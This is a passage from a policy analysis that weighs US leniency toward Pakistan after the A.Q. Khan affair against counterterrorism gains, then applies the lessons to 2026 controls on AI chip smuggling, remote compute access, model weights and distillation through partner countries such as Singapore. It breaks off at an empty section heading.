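Pakistan's best-known counterterrorism successes after the pardon came quickly. In July 2004 its forces seized Ahmed Khalfan Ghailani, a Tanzanian who was one of the FBI's most wanted men. In September they killed Amjad Hussain Farooqi, an associate of the al-Qaeda commander Abu Faraj al-Libbi, according to The Vindicator's *Terrorist suspect found in Pakistan*. They caught al-Libbi in May 2005. Bush called the capture "a critical victory", according to DVIDS's *Bush Lauds Pakistan for Capture of Top al Qaeda General* (2005), and Condoleezza Rice gave Pakistan most of the credit.

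These arrests are weak evidence that leniency helped. Pakistan suspected both Farooqi and al-Libbi of plotting to kill Musharraf, who would have wanted them caught however Washington treated Khan. Pakistan had also made its two most important arrests, of Abu Zubaydah and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, in 2002 and 2003, before the pardon. *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (Kronstadt 2008), a survey for Congress, found that the number of al-Qaeda suspects reported killed or captured in Pakistan had hardly changed since 2004.

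Access to Pakistan's territory was probably worth more than the arrests. *Combating Terrorism* (2008), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, cited Pentagon figures showing that 84 per cent of container cargo and about 40 per cent of fuel for American and allied forces in Afghanistan passed through Pakistan. American Predator drones reportedly flew from a secret Pakistani airbase without needing Islamabad's permission for each flight. Pakistan publicly protested against the drone strikes, but most observers believed that it tacitly allowed them and sometimes supplied intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (May 2012).

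The drone campaign also suggests that American interests depended less on Musharraf's survival than his American supporters had believed. Kronstadt reported fears in Washington that a civilian government would restrict the drones. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, but the army kept control of the nuclear arsenal, and in 2010 the United States carried out 118 strikes, more than in the previous six years combined. If he had fallen in 2004, the transition might have been more violent, and an angrier government might have followed. His departure did not help investigators, however. The new government released Khan from house arrest partly to show its independence from Washington, according to the Arms Control Association's *Learning From the A.Q. Khan Affair*.

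### The Taliban, Abbottabad and the audits

By 2012, Pakistan said its fight against militants had killed more than 37,000 civilians and nearly 6,300 members of its security forces. But its army distinguished between militants who attacked Pakistan and those it found useful in Afghanistan or against India. Al-Qaeda and the Taliban had used Pakistan's tribal areas since 2002 to attack American troops and plan further attacks, according to GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the Use and Oversight of U.S. Coalition Support Funds* (2008).

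Admiral Mike Mullen's testimony in September 2011 was the harshest public criticism of Pakistan from a senior American officer. Arms Control Wonk's *Plain Speaking* (2011) quotes his charge that the Haqqani network enjoyed the Pakistani government's "support and protection". The Hoover Institution listed the attacks he blamed on the group that year, including a truck bomb that wounded 77 American soldiers. Pakistani officials denied his claims, but Mullen said he would not change "a word", according to ABC News' *Mullen Stands by His Pakistan Comments* (2011). Seven months later, the Pentagon called the insurgents' sanctuaries in Pakistan the most critical threat to the American-led effort in Afghanistan. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, helped by the Afghan government's weaknesses and by their own ability to retreat across the border.

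The most embarrassing discovery was that bin Laden had apparently lived in Pakistan for years. American commandos killed him in May 2011 at a house half a mile from the country's leading military academy. The Congressional Research Service wrote that observers saw only two realistic explanations: officials at some level had helped to hide him, or Pakistan's security services had been grossly incompetent. Royce had posed much the same choice about Khan in 2006. No conclusive public evidence showed that Pakistan's leaders had known of bin Laden's presence or of Khan's sales to Libya.

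American payments to Pakistan were also poorly controlled. By May 2008 the Pentagon had reimbursed Pakistan $5.56 billion for supporting American operations. The GAO found that over $2 billion of this covered claims without enough detail for anyone else to recalculate the costs. Among other things, the Pentagon had paid:

- more than $200 million for air defence radar, before American officials in Pakistan questioned whether this was an extra cost of fighting terrorism;
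- about $45 million for roads and bunkers, without evidence that Pakistan had built them;
- an average of more than $19,000 a month per vehicle for a navy fleet of fewer than 20 passenger vehicles.

The Pentagon complained that the auditors had given too little weight to Pakistan's military contribution. Because paperwork is missing, nobody can say how much of the money was spent on fighting terrorists, though the gaps do not prove fraud.

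Overall, Pakistan gave valuable help against al-Qaeda but poor help against the Taliban. Leonard Weiss had warned in the Arms Control Association's history that setting nonproliferation aside might not even achieve the goals Washington put ahead of it. He was largely right about Afghanistan but less so about al-Qaeda.

### How Pakistan responded when Washington withheld money

No one can know whether the United States would have lost this help by pressing Pakistan harder over Khan. The best evidence is how Pakistan behaved when Washington withheld money for other reasons.

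| When | What the United States withheld | What Pakistan did |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | All military and most economic aid, and F-16 fighters that Pakistan had bought | Strengthened its nuclear capability, stoked the insurgency in Kashmir and nurtured the Taliban |
| July 2011 | Up to $800 million in military aid and reimbursements | Said its combat operations would not suffer |
| Late 2011 to mid-2012 | At least $1 billion in reimbursements | Closed NATO's supply roads for seven months, then reopened them after Hillary Clinton said she was sorry for the deaths of Pakistani soldiers |
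| Fiscal 2015–18 | Up to $1.4 billion that depended on action against the Haqqani network | Never did enough for the administration to certify it |
| 2018 | Most security aid | Kept the roads open and helped to arrange talks with the Taliban, but did not end the group's sanctuary |

The 1990s are the hardest case to interpret. Pakistan already wanted a bomb and influence in Kashmir and Afghanistan, so the cut-off of American aid may have changed little. But it left Pakistanis feeling "used and ditched", a phrase Kronstadt quoted, and gave them one less reason to listen to Washington.

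Pride mattered as well as money in 2011, when Pakistan's army stopped claiming reimbursements after the bin Laden raid. These had been worth $100 million to $140 million a month, according to Rana (2011), in *Pakistan stops billing US for ‘war on terror’ costs*. The 2018 suspension followed President Trump's accusation that Pakistan had given the United States "nothing but lies & deceit", which the Federation of American Scientists (2018) called false. Pakistan then helped with the Taliban talks, but this is weak evidence that pressure worked, because Pakistan had long favoured a negotiated settlement.

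None of these disputes ended the relationship. American security aid fell by 73 per cent between 2011 and 2015, Dawn reported. But in April 2015 the State Department approved a possible $952 million sale of attack helicopters and missiles to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (2015).

### Full sanctions on the state

If Washington had imposed full sanctions in 2004, Pakistan would still have hunted the men who wanted to kill Musharraf, but it would almost certainly have kept Khan and stopped relaying his answers. It would probably also have restricted American use of its roads and bases, as it did in late 2011, when it evicted American personnel from the Shamsi airfield.

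The United States might have coped with losing the supply roads through Pakistan to Afghanistan in 2004. The Congressional Research Service found that the closure of those roads in 2011–12 was not "the logistical catastrophe" that many pundits had expected. By then the United States had another supply route through Russia and Central Asia, which it had not developed in 2004, but it also had far more troops to supply.

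Sanctions could have hurt Pakistan more than the 1990 cut-off did. In June 2004 Husain Haqqani, a former adviser to two Pakistani prime ministers, wrote in *Why the General amnesty?* that Washington was helping Pakistan obtain $1.7 billion a year from international lenders, on top of $600 million in aid. Losing both might have brought the army to negotiate. But Pakistan's generals had seen Washington drop its sanctions twice when it needed help in Afghanistan, and American troops were now fighting there. The generals could reasonably have expected to outlast another round, so the administration was right to reject sanctions.

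### Quiet pressure backed by part of the aid

Bush pressed Musharraf privately. In September 2005 he told Vladimir Putin that he wanted to know what Khan and his associates had said, and that he kept reminding Musharraf of it, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005). But nothing public suggests that Bush told Musharraf what the consequences of refusing would be.

The White House was willing to press another partner. In April 2004 Bush wrote to Turkey's prime minister about the Turkish investigation of the network and hoped for results by that summer's NATO summit in Istanbul. *U.S. Efforts to Turn Libya and Dismantle the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Proliferation* (Pan and Fly, 2009), a record prepared for the White House, summarises the letter. It also lists a June 2008 paper on "next steps" on Khan, which was still classified. Senior officials had approved that paper, so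 they evidently still considered the matter open.

Washington could quietly question Pakistan's claims for military reimbursement, and refuse some of them, without losing its cooperation. In 2006 the Pentagon asked Pakistan for better records, and Pakistan supplied more detail. American officials in Islamabad then began checking the claims. The share that Washington rejected or deferred rose from 2 or 3 per cent to about 22 per cent in the claims it processed in February 2008. Pakistan did not close the supply roads in response. This is only limited evidence that quiet pressure could have worked in the Khan case, because military invoices were much less sensitive than Khan's files.

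Washington could have privately held back part of the military aid until Pakistan produced the network's order and payment records or let investigators question Mohammed Farooq. Pakistan would probably have handed over some papers, and perhaps allowed a supervised interview with one of Khan's subordinates. It had sent centrifuge parts to the IAEA in 2005, after months of hesitation. It would probably still have refused to let investigators question Khan, because he had accused army chiefs.

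The strongest evidence against quiet pressure is that Pakistan gave up large sums rather than meet the Haqqani condition. But the army valued the Haqqanis as allies in Afghanistan, and it had no such reason to protect twenty-year-old shipping papers. Pakistan would have resisted handing over records that exposed suppliers it still used. Quiet pressure was still the most promising of the options Washington did not fully try, because it risked little and might have produced documents that investigators could check.

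Washington may have missed a better chance to press Pakistan about Khan just after September 11, when American leverage was greatest. It gave Musharraf seven demands, and The Nation's *Bush, Pakistan and the Bomb* pointed out that none concerned Khan. However, intelligence officers were still watching the network, and a demand to stop Khan would have warned him.

### Naming Pakistan without a penalty

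The administration could also have declared that a Pakistani state laboratory had supplied centrifuges abroad, then waived any penalty and continued the aid. It would have had to leave the bomb design out of the declaration, because an official finding about that could have revived the old nuclear sanctions.

Haqqani recommended something close to this. He accepted that Washington might keep supporting Musharraf but wanted it to question Musharraf's actions and intentions. He cited the 1971 crisis in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, when the United States put no public pressure on Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan. Yahya kept using force and believed that the Americans would rescue him.

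Mullen's testimony is a less encouraging example, because Pakistan denied his accusations and the sanctuaries remained. Naming KRL in 2004 would probably have had a similar result, with angry denials, some protests and no new information about the network. Pakistan would have had little reason to give up $3 billion in aid over a statement. Musharraf might have suffered politically, although he had already told his own people that the head of KRL had sold nuclear technology.

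The benefit would have been an honest official record. Other governments would have seen that Washington held a partner responsible for its own laboratory, even if it chose not to punish that partner. Congress could also have debated the aid without the administration saying that the facts did not justify sanctions.

### Whether leniency encouraged others

No Pakistani sale of enrichment technology after 2004 has become public. The closest a head of government came to alleging one was in September 2005, when Putin told Bush that Iran's cooperation with Pakistan "still exists". He gave no evidence in the declassified transcript. Bush replied that he had told Musharraf he was worried about transfers to Iran and North Korea, but he did not confirm a sale.

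Some of the evidence critics cited at the time concerned smuggling into Pakistan rather than sales to other countries. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2005 of "continuing evidence" that Pakistan was involved in proliferation, but its new example was the smuggling of American electronics for Pakistan's own weapons. This broke American law but did not give another country the means to build a bomb.

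Nor has another private dealer offered the combination of centrifuges, materials and weapon designs that Khan sold to Libya. Two later cases come closest:

- North Korea helped Syria to build a reactor suited to making plutonium, according to American officials, and Israel bombed it in 2007. But the project began before Khan's pardon, and North Korea was already an outcast facing heavy sanctions, so it hardly needed Pakistan's example.
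- Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman, supplied parts for Iran's missiles, according to American prosecutors. The United States sanctioned him, indicted him and in 2014 offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but China did not hand him over. His case suggests that punishing a dealer by name achieves little while his own government protects him.

This record counts against the prediction that the pardon would produce new Khans, but doesn't disprove it, because nuclear sales can stay hidden for a long time. Khan's first delivery to Iran was made in 1987 and became public only in 2003. But more than 22 years have passed since the pardon, so the lack of a known successor is stronger evidence than it was in 2007.

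Leniency may not explain why no immediate imitator appeared. Few people control a working centrifuge programme, and governments now watch them more closely. Khan also lost his position and spent five years under house arrest, which may have been enough to deter someone in a similar post. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that a harsh sentence was not needed to prevent an immediate imitator.

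### Disagreements in hindsight

George Tenet, who ran the CIA until July 2004, presented the network's exposure as a success in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), as Musharraf had in his own. But Bush concluded in *Decision Points* (2010) that Musharraf had been either unwilling or unable to keep all his promises.

Tenet also defended the years that the CIA spent watching the network before acting. In *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the BBC journalist Gordon Corera explained that if the agencies moved too early, the dealers could "simply go underground" and reappear in an unknown form. Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins were much more critical in *Fallout* (2011), arguing that the delay let dangerous technology spread. The factual question is whether earlier arrests would have stopped the deliveries or scattered the dealers, and it is hard to settle because most of the relevant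 intelligence files are secret.

They also disagree about how much Pakistan held back. Perkovich thought Musharraf kept concealing information vital to preventing future proliferation. David Albright gave Pakistan more credit for its written answers, though he too wanted Pakistan to disclose more. An inventory of what Pakistan supplied and what it refused to supply would settle much of this disagreement, but neither government has published one.

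Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who had worked on nuclear policy, argued in *Eating Grass* (2012) that foreign efforts to stop Pakistan's bomb had strengthened its determination to build one. His book supports the case against full sanctions. It is less relevant to a demand for A.Q. Khan's records in 2004, because Pakistan already had the bomb and would not have had to give it up.

Other disagreements are about values. Chellaney (2021), in *Why the U.S. let Pakistan nuclear scientist AQ Khan off the hook*, called the confession and pardon a "charade". Someone who thinks governments owe the world an honest account of such sales would not accept the arrest of al-Libbi as a substitute.

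Lee Hamilton, the vice-chairman of the 9/11 Commission, called a terrorist with a nuclear weapon "the ultimate nightmare". On that view, fighting al-Qaeda and stopping nuclear sales served the same purpose, but in practice they competed for Musharraf's attention and goodwill. An official who expected another September 11 within months could reasonably put al-Qaeda first, even if that meant knowing less about North Korea's centrifuges. A critic who worried more about the next thirty years could reasonably put stopping nuclear sales first, because a centrifuge design cannot be recalled once it has been sold, and al-Qaeda could replace its captured members.

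## AI chips and model weights that leak through partner countries

In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because it had concluded that chips sent there were unusually likely to be diverted. The requirement covered all of Singapore even though its government was already helping Washington. Singapore was prosecuting people over suspect server purchases, and its officials had joined American agents in inspecting a company under suspicion.

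### What the chip rules cover

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia sells many of the best chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has limited exports of these chips to China, so that Chinese companies have less computing power for advanced models. The latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. In it, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

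Exporters already needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. A buyer could try to avoid this rule by hiding who owned it. Exporters now need a licence for almost every buyer in the five countries the bureau named, so officials can check the customer before the chips leave. Sales to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

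The rule also covers computing power rented over the internet, which lets a Chinese company train its model in a Malaysian data centre without moving any chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which American export rules use to measure computing power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centres already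 above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The bureau will judge applications case by case, so this is not a ban. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Much depends on how well data centres know their customers, since a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a middleman. The bureau therefore requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls the companies they supply.

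The rule came out on 16 November, the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping in China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

### Prosecutions in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation in a case linked to Nvidia chips. It has since charged two more people. The latest, company director Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges on 12 November 2026 (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). The other four, Aaron Woon Guo Jie, Alan Wei Zhaolun, Jenny Lim and Chinese national Li Ming, all face fraud charges. Woon, Wei and Lim also face money laundering charges.

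AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that the charges against Shi concern 917 servers. If each server held eight AI chips, as is common, the total would be about 7,300. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

Taiwan brought a similar case on 24 August 2026, charging nine people over the illegal export of AI servers to China. The servers came from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer, and one of the accused worked for Nvidia, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026).

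American prosecutors have also charged people with diverting servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment in March against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun over servers assembled in the United States. The department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reported that prosecutors unsealed a new indictment in the case on 8 December, charging Liaw, Chang and an added defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao.

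EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) briefly summarises five American prosecutions, describing companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. It also mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

In a joint statement in mid-November, the Trump administration's Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The statement, summarised by the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, also put Commerce's fines for export violations at 18 times the level under President Biden.

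These figures measure enforcement better than they measure smuggling. They leave out chips that investigators have not traced, and they include allegations that courts have not yet tested. A rise in charges and fines could mean that more chips are leaking, that investigators are catching more of them, or both.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The most contested case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore with offices across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Investigators suspect it helped move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

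The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring of chip shipments turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). That month American agents inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singaporean officials took part in the inspection, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). American officials thus questioned a central figure directly, which they are not known to have done with Khan.

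Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025. Its police and customs service were looking into whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when they bought servers. The government maintained in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that no other country had asked it to investigate.

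In September 2025 Singapore asked the United States for help but received only "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore made this complaint public on 12 November 2026, the day its digital minister, Josephine Teo, began a two-day visit to Washington. Both governments then promised to keep discussing the case (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). American officials may have wanted to protect a criminal investigation or intelligence sources, but holding back evidence made it harder for Singapore to build a case, as it had for the Swiss prosecutors pursuing Khan's suppliers.

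By then the case had become a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over extramarital affairs, one of them reportedly with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing denied. Singapore stressed that its own investigation of her had nothing to do with espionage, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

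The scandal also raised doubts about how Washington had handled the case. In *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, Stanciuc (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had stopped its investigation in 2025. Unnamed officials told the Times that Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the investigators that August, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. The investigators declined to meet, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request.

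The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement to correct what they called "inaccurate information". They said Justice had taken the lead in a criminal investigation after the June inspection. Both accounts agree that Justice took over, and a regulator can have good reason to defer to prosecutors. On this evidence, Nvidia's lawyer tried to influence the investigation, but it is not clear that the attempt succeeded.

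The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to explain. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, until the second half of November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." A criminal investigation does not fully explain the delay, because Megaspeed had known since the inspection that it was under suspicion.

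By 24 November the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, Wong (2026) reported in the Straits Times article *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Malaysia had meanwhile begun investigating whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary had gone on to other countries. At the start of December no charges against Megaspeed were public, and the two American departments had not disclosed how many chips they were looking for or their value.

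### How partner governments responded

Singapore's cooperation has a legal limit. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", although it expects companies to take them into account and will act if they use fraud to evade them. Its prosecutors have therefore charged people with lying about purchases, not with breaking American export rules. This works well when a buyer has deceived a supplier about where servers are going, but it might not work against a company that sent chips to China without lying to anyone.

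| Case | Alleged goods | What the partner government did | Who has faced action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | 917 servers in the latest charges | Singapore investigated and prosecuted | Five people |
| Megaspeed | Number and value not public | Singapore joined the American inspection and ran its own investigation; Malaysia opened another | Megaspeed and six related firms, through the blacklist |
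| Taiwan case | AI servers made by Super Micro | Taiwan investigated and prosecuted | Nine people |

The charges and the blacklisting targeted people and firms. The new licence requirement comes closest to a penalty on a state, because it affects honest buyers in Singapore and Malaysia as well as smugglers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was responding to the risk of diversion and did not accuse either government of taking part. The requirement did not cover Taiwan, where prosecutors had charged nine people three months earlier.

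The bureau also threatened further measures against countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule: import restrictions, more chip licensing and a lower status under American export controls, as well as blacklisting the firms and people involved. Washington would not have to show that a government had helped the smugglers. But a government could fail to stop smuggling because it lacks staff or legal powers, and it would be unfair to treat that as tolerance.

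Singapore responded cautiously. Its ministries said they were studying the rule, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). A week later its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore was working with the United States on enforcement.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised that cooperation, saying "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (The Business Times, *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation*, 2026). His praise is compatible with the licence requirement, because a busy trading hub can be a common smuggling route even when its government helps. But Singapore's companies now face the requirement despite that help, so Washington has less to offer other governments in return for cooperating.

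### Checking where chips are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would create a way to find out whether exported chips have moved. First introduced in May 2025, it is one of three chip security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because members of his committee want the measures in the defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

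The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose among several methods:

- **Inspections.** Auditors visit the approved site and check that the chips are still there.
- **Company statements.** The buyer attests to where the chips are.
- **Location signals.** The chip answers a message from a trusted computer at a known place. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance.

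Company statements are by far the weakest of the three, since Singapore's prosecutors allege that such statements were false. Inspections depend on surprise. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which might give a company time to move chips in or out before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The criticism is sound, though the department could require such visits in its own rules.

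Location signals would be harder to fake, but a smuggler could keep a chip offline. The check would then show that the chip had stopped responding but not where it had gone. Investigators would still know which buyer to visit, and could do so within days instead of years.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Since Foster has an interest in the bill and the association has an interest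 in avoiding new costs, a trial on chips already installed abroad would be better evidence than either side's word.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Johor, the chips will correctly report that they are in Johor. Only the new rule on remote access addresses such rentals.

### Model weights

Training a model can take months and large amounts of computing power, but the resulting weights are a file that someone can copy without removing the original. The owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A thief still needs chips to run the model, so chip controls also limit the use of stolen weights.

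American export rules briefly included a specific control on model weights. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the GAO. The control on weights covered "closed-weight" models, whose weights are not published, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Because the threshold was based on the computing used in training, it would have missed a model that reached the same ability with less.

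Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies then had to decide how much risk to take, because the rule had not yet been formally rescinded. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting that nobody had ever enforced it, and removed the export classification for model weights.

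Stealing weights is still a crime under ordinary trade secret and computer intrusion laws, and sanctions can still bar dealings with particular buyers. But American export rules no longer require a specific licence for a model's weights. An American AI company can therefore put its weights in its own Malaysian data centre without a weights licence, and it is also exempt from the new chip licence for Malaysia. These exemptions make sense if American companies are less likely to divert chips, but they don't protect the weights from an employee or a hacker.

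Thieves can steal more than weights from an AI company. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Such recordings could reveal research plans or training methods, which might help a rival build a similar model, but they would not let anyone run OpenAI's models.

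### Copying a model through its outputs

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a technique called distillation, the company sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and may be worse at some tasks, but the company saves part of the cost of developing those abilities.

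In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models, possibly with their government's knowledge. *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (IBTimes UK, 2026) called this stealing the models' capabilities. That is a fair description of the accusation, but it could mislead readers into thinking the companies had obtained the weights.

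Export controls on chips and weights do little to prevent this kind of copying, because the copier needs only access to the model, not the original weights, and could get that access through accounts opened in other countries. A partner government could help by investigating companies that resell access. But the American developer is better placed than any government to notice the copying, because it sees the questions sent to its model, and it can close suspicious accounts.

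## What the Khan case implies for policing AI leaks

A partner government that wants to stop its companies from smuggling chips or reselling access to American models has to pay for inspectors, customs checks and prosecutions. It may decide the effort is not worthwhile if it expects Washington to overlook a leak for the sake of other priorities. Leonard Weiss thought Pakistan had learned a similar lesson from the waivers of the 1980s.

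### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for penalising a partner has four premises:

1. The partner could make a leak less likely by supervising its nationals, at a reasonable cost.
2. Penalties on the people responsible are not enough, because those people are poor, protected or out of reach.
3. The partner expects to lose little if a leak comes to light.
4. It would supervise more closely if it expected to lose more.

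The first two premises follow *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Posner and Sykes 2006), which compares states to employers. A company may have to pay for a driver's crash because the driver cannot pay and because the company can train and watch its drivers. Posner and Sykes argue that a state should answer for its citizens' acts only when it can monitor the citizens cost-effectively and remedies against them are inadequate.

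Khan met both conditions while he ran KRL. Pakistan employed him and could have had someone outside the laboratory check its cargo, and the pardon later protected him from trial. The first condition applies much less well to the parts his middlemen ordered from Malaysia, because Pakistan could not easily have watched a factory there.

The fourth premise can hold even though Khan went on selling in the 1990s, after Pakistan lost most of its American aid. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the Washington research group CNAS, points out that a threat deters a government only if the government believes it can avoid the penalty by behaving well. The 1990 cut-off punished Pakistan for having a bomb. Stopping Khan's exports would not have brought the aid back, so the cut-off gave Pakistan little reason to supervise him.

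Some evidence suggests that states respond to expected penalties. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), a study of American policy since the late 1970s, found that sanctions had deterred states from starting weapons programmes but had not stopped programmes already under way. This supports the fourth premise only indirectly, because deciding not to build a bomb is different from policing a laboratory.

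Pakistan tightened its export controls after 2004, and no later sale is known, even though it escaped state sanctions. Exposure was embarrassing, and Pakistan may have feared a harsher response next time. A partner that escapes sanctions therefore still has some reason to supervise its nationals, though less than if it had been sanctioned.

### A simple deterrence condition

The premises can be reduced to a formula. A government that cares only about cost will supervise when

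*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *E*

Here *C* is the yearly cost of supervision, *p*₀ is the chance of a leak without it, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *E* is the penalty the government expects if a leak happens. That expected penalty is

*E* = *d* × (1 − *w*) × *F*

where *d* is the chance that Washington discovers the leak and traces it to the country, *w* is the chance that it waives the penalty, and *F* is the full penalty. The formulas simplify Posner and Sykes's reasoning, and the waiver term is an addition suggested by Pakistan's history.

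Suppose that supervision costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of a serious leak from 30 to 10 per cent, and that Washington traces half of all leaks. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented.

| Full penalty | Chance of a waiver | Expected yearly saving from supervising | Does a $20 million programme pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | None | $40 million | Yes |
| $400 million | 80% | $8 million | No |
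| $1 billion | 80% | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $250 million | 10% | $22.5 million | Yes |

In the first row, the government expects to pay $200 million after a leak (half of $400 million). Supervision lowers the risk of a leak by 20 percentage points, so it saves the government $40 million. If a waiver is likely, that saving falls to $8 million. Washington could try to compensate by raising the penalty to more than $1 billion, but a smaller penalty that it nearly always imposed would work just as well.

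Very large penalties also give officials a reason not to find anyone responsible. According to the Arms Control Association's history, the United States refused in the 1980s to acknowledge officially that Turkish firms were supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme, because doing so would have forced it to cut off military aid to Turkey, a NATO ally. Posner and Sykes write that excessive penalties also lead to wasteful monitoring. A partner afraid of a ruinous penalty might hold up legitimate chip shipments along with suspicious ones.

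The condition is too simple because it treats a government as a single actor weighing gains and losses. Posner and Sykes acknowledge that officials respond to political losses, which may differ from economic ones. In Pakistan, the army benefited from Khan's suppliers, while civilians would have borne much of the loss of economic aid. The condition also covers only negligence. If a Pakistani general approved the sale to North Korea, as Khan claimed, better supervision of Khan would not have stopped it.

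### How AI leaks differ from nuclear ones

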